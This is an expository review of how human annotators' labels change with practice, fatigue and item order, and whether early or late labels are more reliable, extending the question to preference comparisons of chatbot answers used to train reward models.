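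Labels can also shift from one item to the next without any lasting change in the annotator. For example, an average answer may seem poor after an excellent one. These sequence effects depend on what the annotator has just seen, whereas drift depends on how long they have been working. An annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next texts as less subjective than they otherwise might have.

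Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for such effects by checking whether an annotator's previous label helps to predict the next one once you know the correct answer:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_{t-1} + \beta_2 g_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $y_t$ is the annotator's label for the current item, $y_{t-1}$ is their label for the previous item, and $g_t$ is an expert's label for the current item. If annotators judge each item on its own, $\beta_1$ should be zero. A positive value means labels resemble the previous label more than they should, for example because people use their last score as an anchor. A negative value means people tend to switch, perhaps because they contrast neighbouring items or because they feel a "false" is due after several "true" answers (the gambler's fallacy). For yes-or-no labels, the researchers used the logistic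 version of this model and also accounted for how often each person said "true" overall.

Workers tended to switch answers in both yes-or-no tasks. When workers with at least 60% accuracy judged which of two events came first, $\beta_1$ was −0.57. This is a large effect. If a worker had a 50% chance of choosing "true" after a "false", the chance after a "true" would be only 36%. When they judged whether one sentence follows from another, $\beta_1$ was −0.17, which would lower the same 50% chance to 46%. Ratings of the emotion in news headlines showed no significant effect among good workers, possibly because people rated six other things before returning to the same emotion.

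Ratings of machine translations went the other way, with scores pulled towards the previous score. Each worker rated 100 sentences, so Mathur and colleagues could also see whether the pull changed with practice:

| Part of the task | Good workers | Moderate workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

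Among the good and moderate workers, the bias shrank by about two thirds or more over the task. Mathur and colleagues think these workers were getting used to the task and calibrating their scale. This is evidence that they improved within a hundred items, when one might have expected them to tire. The rejected workers showed no such trend, perhaps because they weren't trying.

A slow drift can also produce a positive $\beta_1$. If someone gradually becomes harsher, their late scores will all be too low, and neighbouring scores will resemble each other even though neither influenced the other. It would help to check whether the score from ten items back predicts the current score as well as the previous score does, since drift would affect both in a similar way. Slow drift can't explain negative values, so the switching in the yes-or-no tasks is clearer evidence that one label affects the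 next. The switching also suggests another explanation for the Setswana runs that doesn't involve declining quality. If the students at first avoided giving the same label twice in a row, and this habit faded with practice, their runs would have grown longer as their labels got better.

Random assignment avoids the ambiguity. In *How One Microtask Affects Another* (2016), Newell and Ruths had people describe ten images with five labels each. The first five images showed food for one group and other cultural scenes, such as dance and sport, for the other. The last five were the same for everyone. A simple classifier could tell which group a person was in about 76% of the time from the labels for the shared images, so the first five images had changed what people wrote. The food group mentioned food less often than the other group, but used a wider range of food words.

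A second experiment rotated the order of the shared images to see how long the influence lasts. On a scale from 0% (identical patterns of labels) to 100% (no overlap), the groups' labels differed by at least 28% on the first shared image. By the fifth, the difference had dropped to 12%, which was still statistically significant. The labels were free descriptions with no correct answer, so the effect on a choice between two or three fixed labels may well be smaller.

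Sequence effects do the most damage when every annotator sees the items in the same order, because then everyone's labels shift the same way. In the translation task, sentences that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one, and averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the difference to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each annotator, so that the effects of neighbouring items largely cancel out when the labels are combined. Changes from practice or fatigue remain visible, because they depend on how many items each annotator has already labelled.

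## Whether early labels are noisier or follow a different standard

With practice, an annotator may make fewer mistakes, or may start to apply a different rule. Räbiger took the better scores of predictors trained on late labels as a sign that late labels are more reliable, but this only follows if all the labels are attempts to apply the same rule. A predictor trained on late labels could also have scored better if the student had been just as careful at the start but had meant something different by "negative".

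### Different test tweets for the two predictors

Apart from the question of rules, the comparison has a simpler problem, which is that the two predictors were tested on different sets of tweets. In a 50-tweet session, the predictor trained on tweets 1 to 20 was tested on tweets 21 to 50, while the one trained on tweets 31 to 50 was tested only on tweets 21 to 30. The tweets were in random order, so neither test was harder on average, but the difference may still matter.

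The distance between training and test tweets does matter if an annotator's standard keeps moving. On average, early training labels are 25 tweets away from the labels they are used to predict, while late training labels are only 15 away. In the 150-tweet sessions, the distances are 75 and 55. Suppose a student makes mistakes at a constant rate and has no learning phase, but their line between positive and negative moves slightly with every tweet. Labels given close together will then match better than labels given far apart, and the late-trained predictor will do better because its training tweets are closer to its test tweets.

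Testing both predictors only on tweets 21 to 30 would fix this. The average distance would be 15 tweets for each, so a steady drift would favour neither. In the long sessions, testing on tweets 41 to 110 would work the same way.

A shared test would not fix the larger problem, because the tweets in the middle all carry labels from the steady phase. The comparison would measure how well a student's early labels match that student's later judgement, not whether they are correct. If a student replaced a sensible rule with a worse one, the predictor trained on the early labels would still score lower.

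### Two explanations that predict the same scores

A small calculation shows how much the two explanations can overlap. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a predictor copies the label of a tweet so similar that any consistent rule would give both tweets the same label.

First, suppose that annotators follow one rule throughout but mislabel 25% of tweets at random early on and 10% later. If the predictor copies a late label to predict another late label, it succeeds when both labels are correct or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If it copies an early label instead, it succeeds 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time.

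Suppose instead that annotators slip on 10% of tweets throughout, but their early rule gives the opposite label from their later rule for one tweet in five. For example, they might at first treat rhetorical questions as factual and later as opinions. Where the two rules agree, an early label matches a late one 82% of the time. Where they conflict, the labels match only if exactly one is a slip, which happens 18% of the time. Overall, the predictor succeeds 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 69% of the time.

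| Label copied from | Label to predict | More slips at first | Different rule at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Late | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Early | Late | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Early | Early | 0.625 | 0.82 |

Räbiger's comparison covers only the first two rows, and an experiment of that size could not distinguish 0.70 from 0.69. The explanations differ clearly in the last row, because an annotator who makes many slips at first is hard to predict even from their own early labels, while one who starts with a different rule is as predictable at the start as at the end.

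Which predictor does better on early tweets also depends on why the early labels differ. If they contain more slips, the predictor trained on late labels still does better, by 0.70 to 0.625. If they follow a different rule, the predictor trained on early labels does better, by 0.82 to 0.69, and by Räbiger's reasoning we would conclude that the early labels were the reliable ones.

The second labelling session that *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* proposes wouldn't show whether early labels are noisier or follow a different standard. Annotators should retain what they learned through a short break, whether they learned to avoid slips or adopted a new rule, so under either explanation the second session should start the way the first one ended.

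### What happens with more neighbours

Räbiger's results do contain one clue, which is that the gap between the two predictors shrank as the number of neighbours, *k*, grew. Voting among neighbours can cancel out random slips, but it can't correct a rule that all the neighbours share. In the calculation above, if every neighbour is near-identical, the scores against late labels become:

| Neighbours | More slips at first: early-trained | More slips at first: late-trained | Different rule at first: early-trained | Different rule at first: late-trained |
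|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The gap falls from 12 points to 4 if annotators make more slips at first, but grows from 13 points to 16 if they start with a different rule. A shrinking gap is therefore some evidence for early slips.

This is weak evidence, though. Nine neighbours are almost half of a 20-tweet training set, and most of them won't be very similar to the tweet in question. Both predictors will therefore tend to return the student's most common label, which closes the gap whatever caused it. If slips caused the gap, the early-trained predictor should also improve a lot as *k* grows, but the scores Räbiger plots are almost flat.

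### Testing every phase on every phase

A better experiment would train one predictor on early labels and another on late labels, then test both on early and late labels that neither had seen. Both predictors would need to train on the same number of labels and be tested on the same tweets. If there are only 20 early tweets, researchers can test the early predictor on early labels by training it on 19 tweets, predicting the label of the remaining one, and repeating this for each tweet.

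Researchers don't have to choose between the two explanations, because the three scores also show how much each contributes. Let *EE*, *EL* and *LL* be the early-to-early, early-to-late and late-to-late scores, and let *d* be the share of tweets on which the early and late rules conflict. With two labels and independent slips,

$$1 - 2d = \frac{2\,EL - 1}{\sqrt{(2\,EE - 1)(2\,LL - 1)}}$$

If there are only extra slips, the right side is 0.40 / 0.40 = 1, so *d* is 0. If there is only a different rule, the right side is 0.384 / 0.64 = 0.6, so *d* is 0.2. In a mixed case, annotators might slip on 20% of early tweets and also apply a different rule to 10% of them. The early-to-late score is again 0.69, but the early-to-early score is 0.68, and the formula correctly gives *d* = 0.1. Psychologists use the same idea, called the correction for attenuation, to estimate how strongly two traits are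 related when the tests for both are imperfect.

Most tweets have no near-identical match, so all the scores will be lower in practice. This does not bias the estimate of *d* if the neighbours are equally good matches in both phases, because the reduction then cancels out of the fraction. However, it makes differences between the scores harder to detect. The 23 students who labelled 50 tweets would provide 460 early-to-early predictions, which is easily enough to distinguish 0.625 from 0.82, but perhaps too few to distinguish the much closer scores that real tweets would produce.

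A high early-to-early score also doesn't mean that the early labels are good. A program that compares words can easily predict the labels of a beginner who goes by keywords or calls nearly everything negative. Researchers should therefore correct the scores for chance and check how often each label appears in each phase. A low score can mislead too. If a student decides at tweet 10 that rhetorical questions are opinions, their first 20 labels will contradict each other, and the calculation will treat the change of rule as a series of careless mistakes.

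Each annotator should see the items in a different random order. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgements depend on the order in which they see the items. If everyone gets the same order, the early labels all belong to the same few items, and researchers can't tell whether annotators were still learning or the first items were harder. With separate random orders, each item gets early labels from some people and late labels from others, so researchers can compare early and late labels on the same items without asking anyone to label an item twice.

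Gold labels can't replace the early-to-early test, because early accuracy can be almost the same whether annotators make more slips or follow a different rule. In the calculation, if the gold labels follow the late rule, early accuracy is 75% with more slips and 74% with a different rule, and late accuracy is 90% either way. Gold labels can, however, show which of two rules is the intended one, provided that an intended rule exists. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, warn that vague guidelines lead people to interpret a category differently, and that screening for poor work can then reject honest annotators.

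### A crossed design in practice

Researchers have used a crossed design to compare versions of a task, though not to compare early and late labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers to five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language. One version asked both questions on a single screen. Others used separate screens, or had workers answer one question for up to 50 tweets before starting the other. Each version collected three labels per tweet on the same 3,000 tweets. The researchers then trained language models on each version's labels and tested them on the labels from all five.

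Some versions produced labels that were harder for every model to predict, and some produced models that did worse on every version's test labels. You'd expect this pattern if the versions differed in noise. If they had led people to apply clearly different rules, models should have done best on test labels from their own version, but they didn't.

But the share of offensive labels did differ between versions, from 51.6% on the single screen to 59.0% when people answered the offensiveness question for all their tweets first. The crossed comparison could miss such a shift because Kern and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on offensive tweets and the accuracy on the rest. A model trained on more lenient annotators' labels loses accuracy on offensive tweets and gains it on the rest, and the two changes can offset each other. The early and late phases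 of a session could differ in the same way, which is another reason to report how often annotators use each label.

Kern and colleagues found that models were worse at predicting offensive-language labels given in a second pass through the tweets than those given in a first pass. They suggest fatigue as an explanation, but the hate speech labels showed no similar difference.

They also point out that whether such effects count as noise depends on whether a correct label exists. If one does, the effects are noise, but if the labels from all versions of the screen are equally valid, the researchers have changed the concept being labeled by changing the screen.

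### Before and after the main work

In the closest recent test of early against late labels, Markiewicz and colleagues had 25 annotators label 150 dialogues (30 each) before and after their main work. The language models had to predict the labels given in the main phase. Because that phase lies between the two rounds, a steady drift shouldn't favour either round.

The last-round labels did slightly better as examples, by at most 0.015 in Jaccard similarity. DeepSeek scored 0.383 without any examples. Thirty first-round examples raised this by 0.138 and thirty last-round examples raised it by 0.153, so the gain from the later labels was about a tenth larger.

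The largest gain is about three times the standard deviation across ten runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of examples. The gain for three examples is much smaller than that standard deviation. But all the runs draw on the same annotators and dialogues, so they don't show whether another 25 people would produce the same result.

These scores correspond to the early-to-late and late-to-late rows of the table, so we can't tell from them whether the early labels contain more slips or follow a different rule. The researchers could still compute the early-to-early score by training on some of the first-round dialogues and testing on the rest.

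Annotators may have started applying a different rule after the first round, when the team held a calibration session to answer questions. The team avoided using any of the dialogues as examples, so the session can't have dictated particular labels, but an answer could still have changed how people understood a technique such as "Liking".

People who label the same dialogues twice may remember some of their first answers and repeat them, which would hide part of the change. They may also notice things on a second reading that anyone would miss on a first, so their labels would improve even if they had not become better at the task. A study could check for this by adding new dialogues to the last round and seeing whether their labels are as good as those for the repeated dialogues.

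The gain disappeared when only two of the five annotators, instead of three, had to mark a technique, and it is less clear what this means. If annotators were making fewer careless mistakes, you might expect a gain here too, because under the looser rule two careless annotators are enough to add a technique that isn't there. But the looser rule also applied to the test labels, and overall scores were much worse. Test labels of that quality could easily hide a gain of 0.015. The disappearance is mainly a reason not to rely heavily on the original gain.

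Annotators kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique on average. The psychologists and communication experts were more consistent with their own earlier labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.514) than the adolescents, parents and teachers were (0.394).

The nearly constant total number of labels turns out to hide opposite changes in these groups:

| Techniques marked per dialogue | First round | Last round |
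|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| Non-experts | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Gap | 0.62 | 0.22 |

Slips could produce this pattern if experts at first missed techniques and non-experts at first marked too many. A simpler explanation is that both groups moved towards a shared standard for how much evidence justifies labelling a technique. The calibration session or weeks of rereading the definitions could have given them that standard.

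Markiewicz and colleagues report follow-up interviews with five annotators, who described some changes that sound like a new standard. They said they had reinterpreted irony as manipulation and looked again for hidden intent in statements they had first considered neutral. One called this a deeper analysis rather than a revision. But the annotators didn't fully understand all of their changes, and some of those may have been inconsistency.

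The annotators' growing confidence is no better as evidence. Their average certainty about an answer rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, but people can become more certain by settling on a rule, even a bad one. One of the five interviewees instead reported finding the later texts more ambiguous and deliberating over them for longer.

### Concept evolution

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this kind of change "concept evolution". A person's idea of a category changes as they label, so their labels become inconsistent. Someone sorting web pages into "cat" and "not cat" will eventually come across a lion, a cat poster and a blog about cats. They have to decide how to label each one, and the decision may conflict with labels they gave earlier. They had no rule about lions when they gave those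 earlier labels, so the labels weren't slips.

*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes a test of how common this is. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label 81.7% of the time. We can't tell from that figure alone whether their concepts changed, since a constant slip rate of 10% would produce almost the same agreement.

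The test therefore compared how many labels changed in each direction. If people make mistakes at a constant rate, about as many labels should switch from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". For six of the nine experts, significantly more labels switched in one direction than in the other. With 200 pages and two labels, an average expert would have changed about 37 labels, and a split of 25 to 12 would be statistically significant.

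This result rules out a constant slip rate for most of the experts, but it doesn't quite prove that their concepts changed. Suppose that only 40 of the 200 pages belong to the category, and that an expert's slip rate falls from 15% to 5% while their rule stays the same. Most of the early slips are then pages wrongly labelled "yes", because 160 of the pages should be labelled "no". When the expert labels the pages again, about 25 labels switch from "yes" to "no" and 12 switch the other way, which the test would count as a significant difference. If half the pages had belonged to the category, the switches would have balanced. A test of symmetry is therefore only good evidence for a changed rule if the categories are about equally common or the slip rate is known to be stable. For experts who label web pages, a threefold drop in slips is possible, but it seems less likely than a change of mind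 about a few borderline kinds of page.

Greater care alone would also have reduced the count of the social influence label "Liking" if annotators had wrongly added it to many dialogues in the first round. Greater care doesn't explain as easily why they replaced "Liking" with "Labeling" in 15 cases.

Better evidence that people's concepts evolve comes from a study in which Kulesza and colleagues let people sort items into groups within each category. Amershi explains that people can tag a group, for example as "lions", and later move, merge or split it. With this tool, people revised their labels significantly more often and labelled more consistently. Grouping items does little to prevent lapses of attention, so much of the original inconsistency probably came from decisions that people had forgotten or reconsidered. The tool may also have made people take more care in general.

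### What repeated labels can and can't show

Tests of an annotator's consistency have the same ambiguity. In the two-week test by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators repeated 74.4% of their labels for whether a text was offensive. That figure would result if annotators slipped on 15% of the texts on both occasions, or if they never slipped but changed their rule for about a quarter of the texts.

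Abercrombie and colleagues combined this measure with agreement between annotators. If annotators repeat their own labels but differ from each other, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they agree with neither their own earlier labels nor each other, the item is probably ambiguous, or the work is poor. If their standards changed in the same way, they would agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels. About 9% of the items fit this pattern, which could easily be chance with only 16 annotators.

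The attempt to validate this scheme failed. Two researchers judged whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and they had trouble agreeing. Kappa ranged from 0.02 for one task to 0.47 for another, and the final judgements showed no significant relation to the two agreement measures. Outsiders evidently can't recover the reason for a changed label by reading the item. It would be better to ask annotators for a short reason when they give the label, which would help distinguish a rule ("it's only a question") from a slip ("I misread it").

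In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either annotator's did with their own first scores, so both seem to have moved to the same new standard.

The choice of texts could have produced this convergence. Many were texts on which the two annotators' first scores were far apart, by more than 50 points in the most extreme group. When the gap is that large, one of the first scores tends to be unusually far off, so almost any second attempt would bring the scores closer together. Scores also changed on the texts where the annotators had first agreed, mostly by up to 25 points. To test whether annotators converge, a study would have to choose the texts at random.

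The calculations above all treat mismatches that don't follow a fixed rule as random, but mismatches can be regular in other ways. For example, in two of the three Sumerian myths, Shvets found that the expert's readings were shifted by one step about twice as often as chance would predict. Shvets designed the test after noticing this pattern, so other readers may not show it.

### Is the later standard better?

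If an annotator's rule did change, there is a good case for calling the change legitimate refinement rather than error. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed people grading AI outputs and found that they needed criteria to grade the outputs but also needed to grade outputs to discover their criteria. It calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". If people can't know their standard before they have seen some items, their first labels follow a provisional rule, and revising that rule is part of doing the job properly.

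*Who Validates the Validators?* is about people who set their own criteria, whereas crowd annotators usually follow a guideline someone else wrote. Annotators probably rely less on labeling examples to work out their criteria when the guideline is detailed, but the guideline for the debate tweets wasn't.

*iRULER* (2026), a system for revising writing with AI feedback, provides a stronger argument for refinement. Its users wrote their own grading criteria, applied them to real pieces of writing, and found logical flaws in the criteria. When someone discovers that two of their criteria contradict each other, the old version was wrong by their own standards, so the repair is an improvement even without a gold label to check it against.

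An annotator's standard can change without improving. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) examines whether people's criteria really develop or people are just responding to the particular outputs they see. Some of its participants' concerns became less prominent once they had concrete outputs, possibly because the outputs narrowed their attention. Language models that wrote criteria showed a similar tendency. In the same way, somebody who reads forty furious debate tweets may stop regarding mild criticism as negative without having learned anything about what "negative" should mean.

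Showing each annotator the items in a separate random order could help distinguish refinement from mere adaptation. Annotators who began with different items should gradually come to agree if they are learning from the items what a category should include, but there is no reason to expect this if they are only adapting to whatever they happened to see. Results from the social influence study were mixed on this test, since agreement rose slightly among experts but not among non-experts. Even convergence wouldn't prove that the shared standard is right, because annotators can all adopt the same convenient shortcut.

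Consistent late labels can also be misleading. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. When an annotator does this, their late labels become very predictable, and a predictor trained on them will score well even though they no longer express what the annotator thinks. This is a serious problem for any method that judges a person's early labels by their late ones.

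The choice of standard also depends on what the labels are for. After hundreds of debate tweets, an annotator knows the running jokes and recognises quotations from the candidates, so their late labels may capture what the writers meant. A team that wants to know how a tweet strikes a first-time reader might reasonably prefer labels from the first few minutes, as long as they don't contain many careless mistakes.

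## Whether people who compare AI answers show the same learning effect

Most of the evidence comes from people who sort items into categories, such as positive and negative tweets. Someone who compares two chatbot answers has no list of labels to learn and often no correct answer to find. Nobody appears to have published a study that trains one predictor on people's early preference comparisons and another on their late ones, then compares the two. The best evidence that the learning effect carries over comes from economics, where researchers ask people to make a series of choices and estimate how random each choice is. People often choose more erratically at first, but this tends to last for fewer choices than the 20 to 40 tweets that the students in Räbiger's study seemed to need.

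### What preference data shows so far

Small studies of AI answers collect too few comparisons from each person to test for learning. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 821 judgements from 87 participants, or about nine each. If people need 20 comparisons to learn the task, every label in that dataset came from someone who was still learning it.

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour during long sessions among five professional annotators who chose between two answers. Du doesn't define quality, so it's hard to know what this number means. The annotators had already received two hours of training and labelled 100 practice examples with feedback, so a learning phase of the length Räbiger found would have ended before the measurements began.

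*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) tested whether seven trained annotators got better at coding AI responses for 20 attributes. They coded responses, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded responses again. The researchers measured each person's gain against gold labels from three experts. This design can show whether people's judgments of AI text move closer to those of experts, but it can't separate the effect of practice from that of the workshop. Coding attributes is also closer to labelling tweets than to choosing the better of two answers.

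Testing for a learning effect properly requires many comparisons per person and a record of their order. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the most widely used preference datasets lack repeated items or timing information.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which is large enough to test for this learning effect. It contains preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, who were paid by the hour and so had less reason to rush than people paid by the item. The most active annotator completed 249 conversations and the median annotator completed 26, so about 1,800 people completed at least 26. Räbiger's experiment had 44 students.

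If the order of each person's conversations is available, researchers could train one predictor on everyone's first ten conversations and another on the same people's 17th to 26th, then test both on the six in between. Ten conversations are too few to train a good predictor for one person, but pooling everyone's would give each predictor about 18,000. Both would use data from the same people, so differences between annotators couldn't explain a gap between the predictors' scores.

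### The first choices in economics experiments

In a stated-choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in price and other features. Economists usually assume that each option has some value *V* to the person and that choices are partly random. With two options, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu (V_A - V_B)}}$$

The scale parameter *μ* measures how closely choices follow the values. If A is better by one unit, people choose it 62% of the time when *μ* is 0.5, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Researchers take a rise in *μ* over a series of choices as a sign of learning and a fall as a sign of fatigue or boredom. The Bradley–Terry model behind reward models is the same formula with *μ* fixed at 1, so it treats an annotator's first and hundredth comparisons as equally reliable.

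In *The first time is the hardest*, Carlsson, Mørkbak and Olsen (2012) had people make 16 choices between chicken breast fillets. The last eight choices were identical to the first eight, so harder items can't explain a difference between the halves. People chose less randomly the second time, mainly because the first two choices had been very random.

People's preferences about price also changed between the halves. Carlsson and colleagues found mostly institutional learning, in which people learn how the task works, rather than preference learning, in which they learn what they want. The first roughly corresponds to making fewer slips, and the second to adopting a changed standard.

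Other experiments have produced almost every possible pattern. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, review many of them, including these:

| Choices per person | How randomness changed |
|---|---|
| 4 | Lower in the last choice than in the first |
| 5 | Fell during the series |
| 8 | No change |
| 9 | No change |
| 12 | Higher in the second half |
| Up to 16 | Rose during the series |
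| 16 | Highest in the middle, lowest in the last choice |
| 16, with five options each | Fell over the first ten choices |
| 96 | Fell, then rose |

Two more of the experiments found learning over the first six or nine choices, followed by fatigue. *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014) also describes the evidence as mixed.

Hess and colleagues suspect that many earlier studies showed everyone the choices in the same order, which would make it hard to separate the effect of position from the difficulty of particular choices. They therefore analysed several surveys of up to 16 choices that shuffled the order for each person. The randomness of people's answers differed somewhat between positions but showed no general upward trend, and allowing for the differences hardly affected the results. What people cared about shifted during some surveys, which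 the researchers think may reflect people discovering their preferences.

They also found that people relied less on "constants", which capture a tendency to pick an option for reasons other than its listed features, as the surveys went on. An annotator who favours whichever answer is on the left has a similar tendency, and researchers could easily check whether it fades with practice.

Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, found that showing people the tasks in advance changed the effects of order on their preferences but didn't remove them. A practice choice could also prepare people, but *Learning how to choose* warns that it can influence later choices by giving them a starting point. For example, if an annotator's practice pair contains one superb answer, they may judge the next few pairs against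 it.

All this makes a short learning phase in preference comparisons plausible. But these experiments use options with a few features, such as price and origin. Two long answers to a medical question take much more work to compare, and people may need longer to settle on a method.

### Practice without feedback

Annotators who give their own preferences get no feedback on whether they were right, so it matters whether people can learn without it. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, with no feedback and the option to put off a choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% of them made choices that fit a single ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first round. They also decided faster.

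This is good evidence that repetition alone can make choices more consistent. The order of the menus can't explain the gain, because it was the same in the first and last rounds. But annotators normally see new pairs of answers, whereas these people saw the same lotteries repeatedly and could remember their choices. People can also be perfectly consistent by following a convenient rule, such as always picking the lottery with the biggest top prize, without thinking about the odds.

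About a quarter of the participants were consistent in all 75 decisions, and about half of this group seemed indifferent between at least two lotteries. Switching between two equally good options isn't a mistake. Some annotators who change their minds about which of two similar answers is better may also be indifferent. Practice wouldn't make those choices more stable.

In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen found no sign of learning between sessions. They had 25 people make 12 choices between bags of apples, knowing they would have to buy one of the bags they chose, and repeat the choices two weeks later. Agreement between the two sessions was very good, and the randomness of people's choices didn't differ significantly. However, if only the first two choices in a session are erratic, averaging over all 12 will hide much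 of the effect, and 25 people are too few to detect what remains.

Mørkbak and Olsen also review earlier studies that repeated a survey with the same people. Participants made the same choice 75% to 87% of the time over four months, 64% after six months, and a little over half the time after a year. The studies differ in the number of options and how close those options were, so the comparison is rough, but the 68% agreement after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't suggest that preferences between AI answers are unusually stable.

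### How much there is to learn

Comparisons may still need less practice than other labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read the answers they were comparing, cites earlier work that found comparisons more reliable than ratings, with less variation between annotators. This makes sense because someone who rates answers from 1 to 100 has to decide what a 70 means and remember it, while someone who compares two answers can see both on the screen. The workers who rated translations for Mathur and colleagues seemed to spend their first few dozen ratings calibrating their scale, which people making comparisons don't have to do.

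People who compare AI answers have to decide what matters in an answer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preferences, more than 6,400 people compared AI answers, with three to five annotators for each pair. The project selected people with relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Its guidelines required annotators to consider whether code contained enough comments and followed established styles.

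An experienced programmer can recognize good code, but the guidelines are unlikely to settle every choice between a well-commented program and a faster one. The programmer has to develop a policy for these choices, much as a student has to decide whether rhetorical questions are opinions. Selecting qualified people therefore shortens the learning phase but probably doesn't remove it. Community Alignment instead told its annotators to rely solely on their own opinions, so they had less to learn about the task, though they may have had more to learn about their own preferences.

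The learning phase would also be harder to find, because Räbiger located it from labelling times and the time for a comparison depends heavily on how long the answers are. Even after researchers adjusted for length, a falling time per word could mean that annotators had stopped reading to the end, not that they had learned the task. Mouse tracking, as used in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, could help to distinguish the two.

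Annotators' judgments can also change for reasons that have little to do with learning the task. Chatbots repeat themselves, and somebody who reads hundreds of their answers may tire of a phrase they first found friendly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites psychological research in which repetition at first makes people like something more, but this effect weakens and reverses after many exposures. Once people notice a pattern, they may also overestimate how common it is.

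The study's evidence for such a change is weak, since only one of its two annotators called more phrases annoying as the work went on. The researchers suggest varying how many examples people see before the ones used for measurement, which would work equally well for AI answers. If people who have just read 200 chatbot answers choose differently from people who have read five, exposure has changed their preferences.

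It isn't obvious which group a developer should listen to. The researchers point out that both are realistic readers, since some users talk to a chatbot every day and others have never tried one. Coyne's account of what annotators are for helps with this choice. If they stand in for the designers, a shift towards the designers' judgement is an improvement. If their authority comes from being representative of the public, heavy exposure may make them less representative, so their early labels could be better.

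### When the answers change too

Developers often collect comparisons while they are still improving the model, so an annotator's late pairs may come from a better chatbot than the early ones. This seriously complicates any comparison of early and late labels. In the formula above, only the product of *μ* and the difference in value affects the choice. If both answers improve but the difference between them shrinks from one unit to half a unit, people will choose the better one 62% of the time instead of 73%, just as they would if *μ* had halved.

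An annotator who is learning can therefore appear not to change. Suppose that practice doubles *μ* from 1 to 2 while the difference in value between the two answers halves. The annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time throughout, and we would wrongly conclude there was no learning phase. If the difference shrinks by more than half, the annotator will seem to be getting worse.

Annotators may also have to learn again when the models improve. Someone who has become good at spotting muddled explanations may have to learn to find subtle mistakes once every explanation is clear. The same person could then go through several learning phases during what looks like one long task.

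Shuffling the pairs would prevent this confusion, but a developer can't include answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. Keeping some pairs from the first model and mixing them in at random throughout the work would be enough. Any change in how people judge those pairs must come from the people, although seeing better answers in between may have caused it.

### People with no settled preference

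Practice can help annotators discover their preferences only if they already have some. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many don't, at least on the value-laden questions that matter most for alignment. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. For other cases, they describe a spectrum from non-attitudes, where people answer only because they were asked, through preferences constructed on the spot, to genuine preferences.

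Their evidence comes from ratings, not comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases in which a person had rated exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases by hand, with a separate category for confusion about the task:

| Type of response | Example | Ratings by one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
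| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The AI repeats the prompt word for word | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The AI agrees with a statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 | 1 |

These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also sorted the cases partly by their own view of whether anyone could care about the content. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but some of these people may instead have still been learning how to use the scale. Someone who rates a polite greeting 50 on their first day and 100 later may have learned that a faultless reply gets 100.

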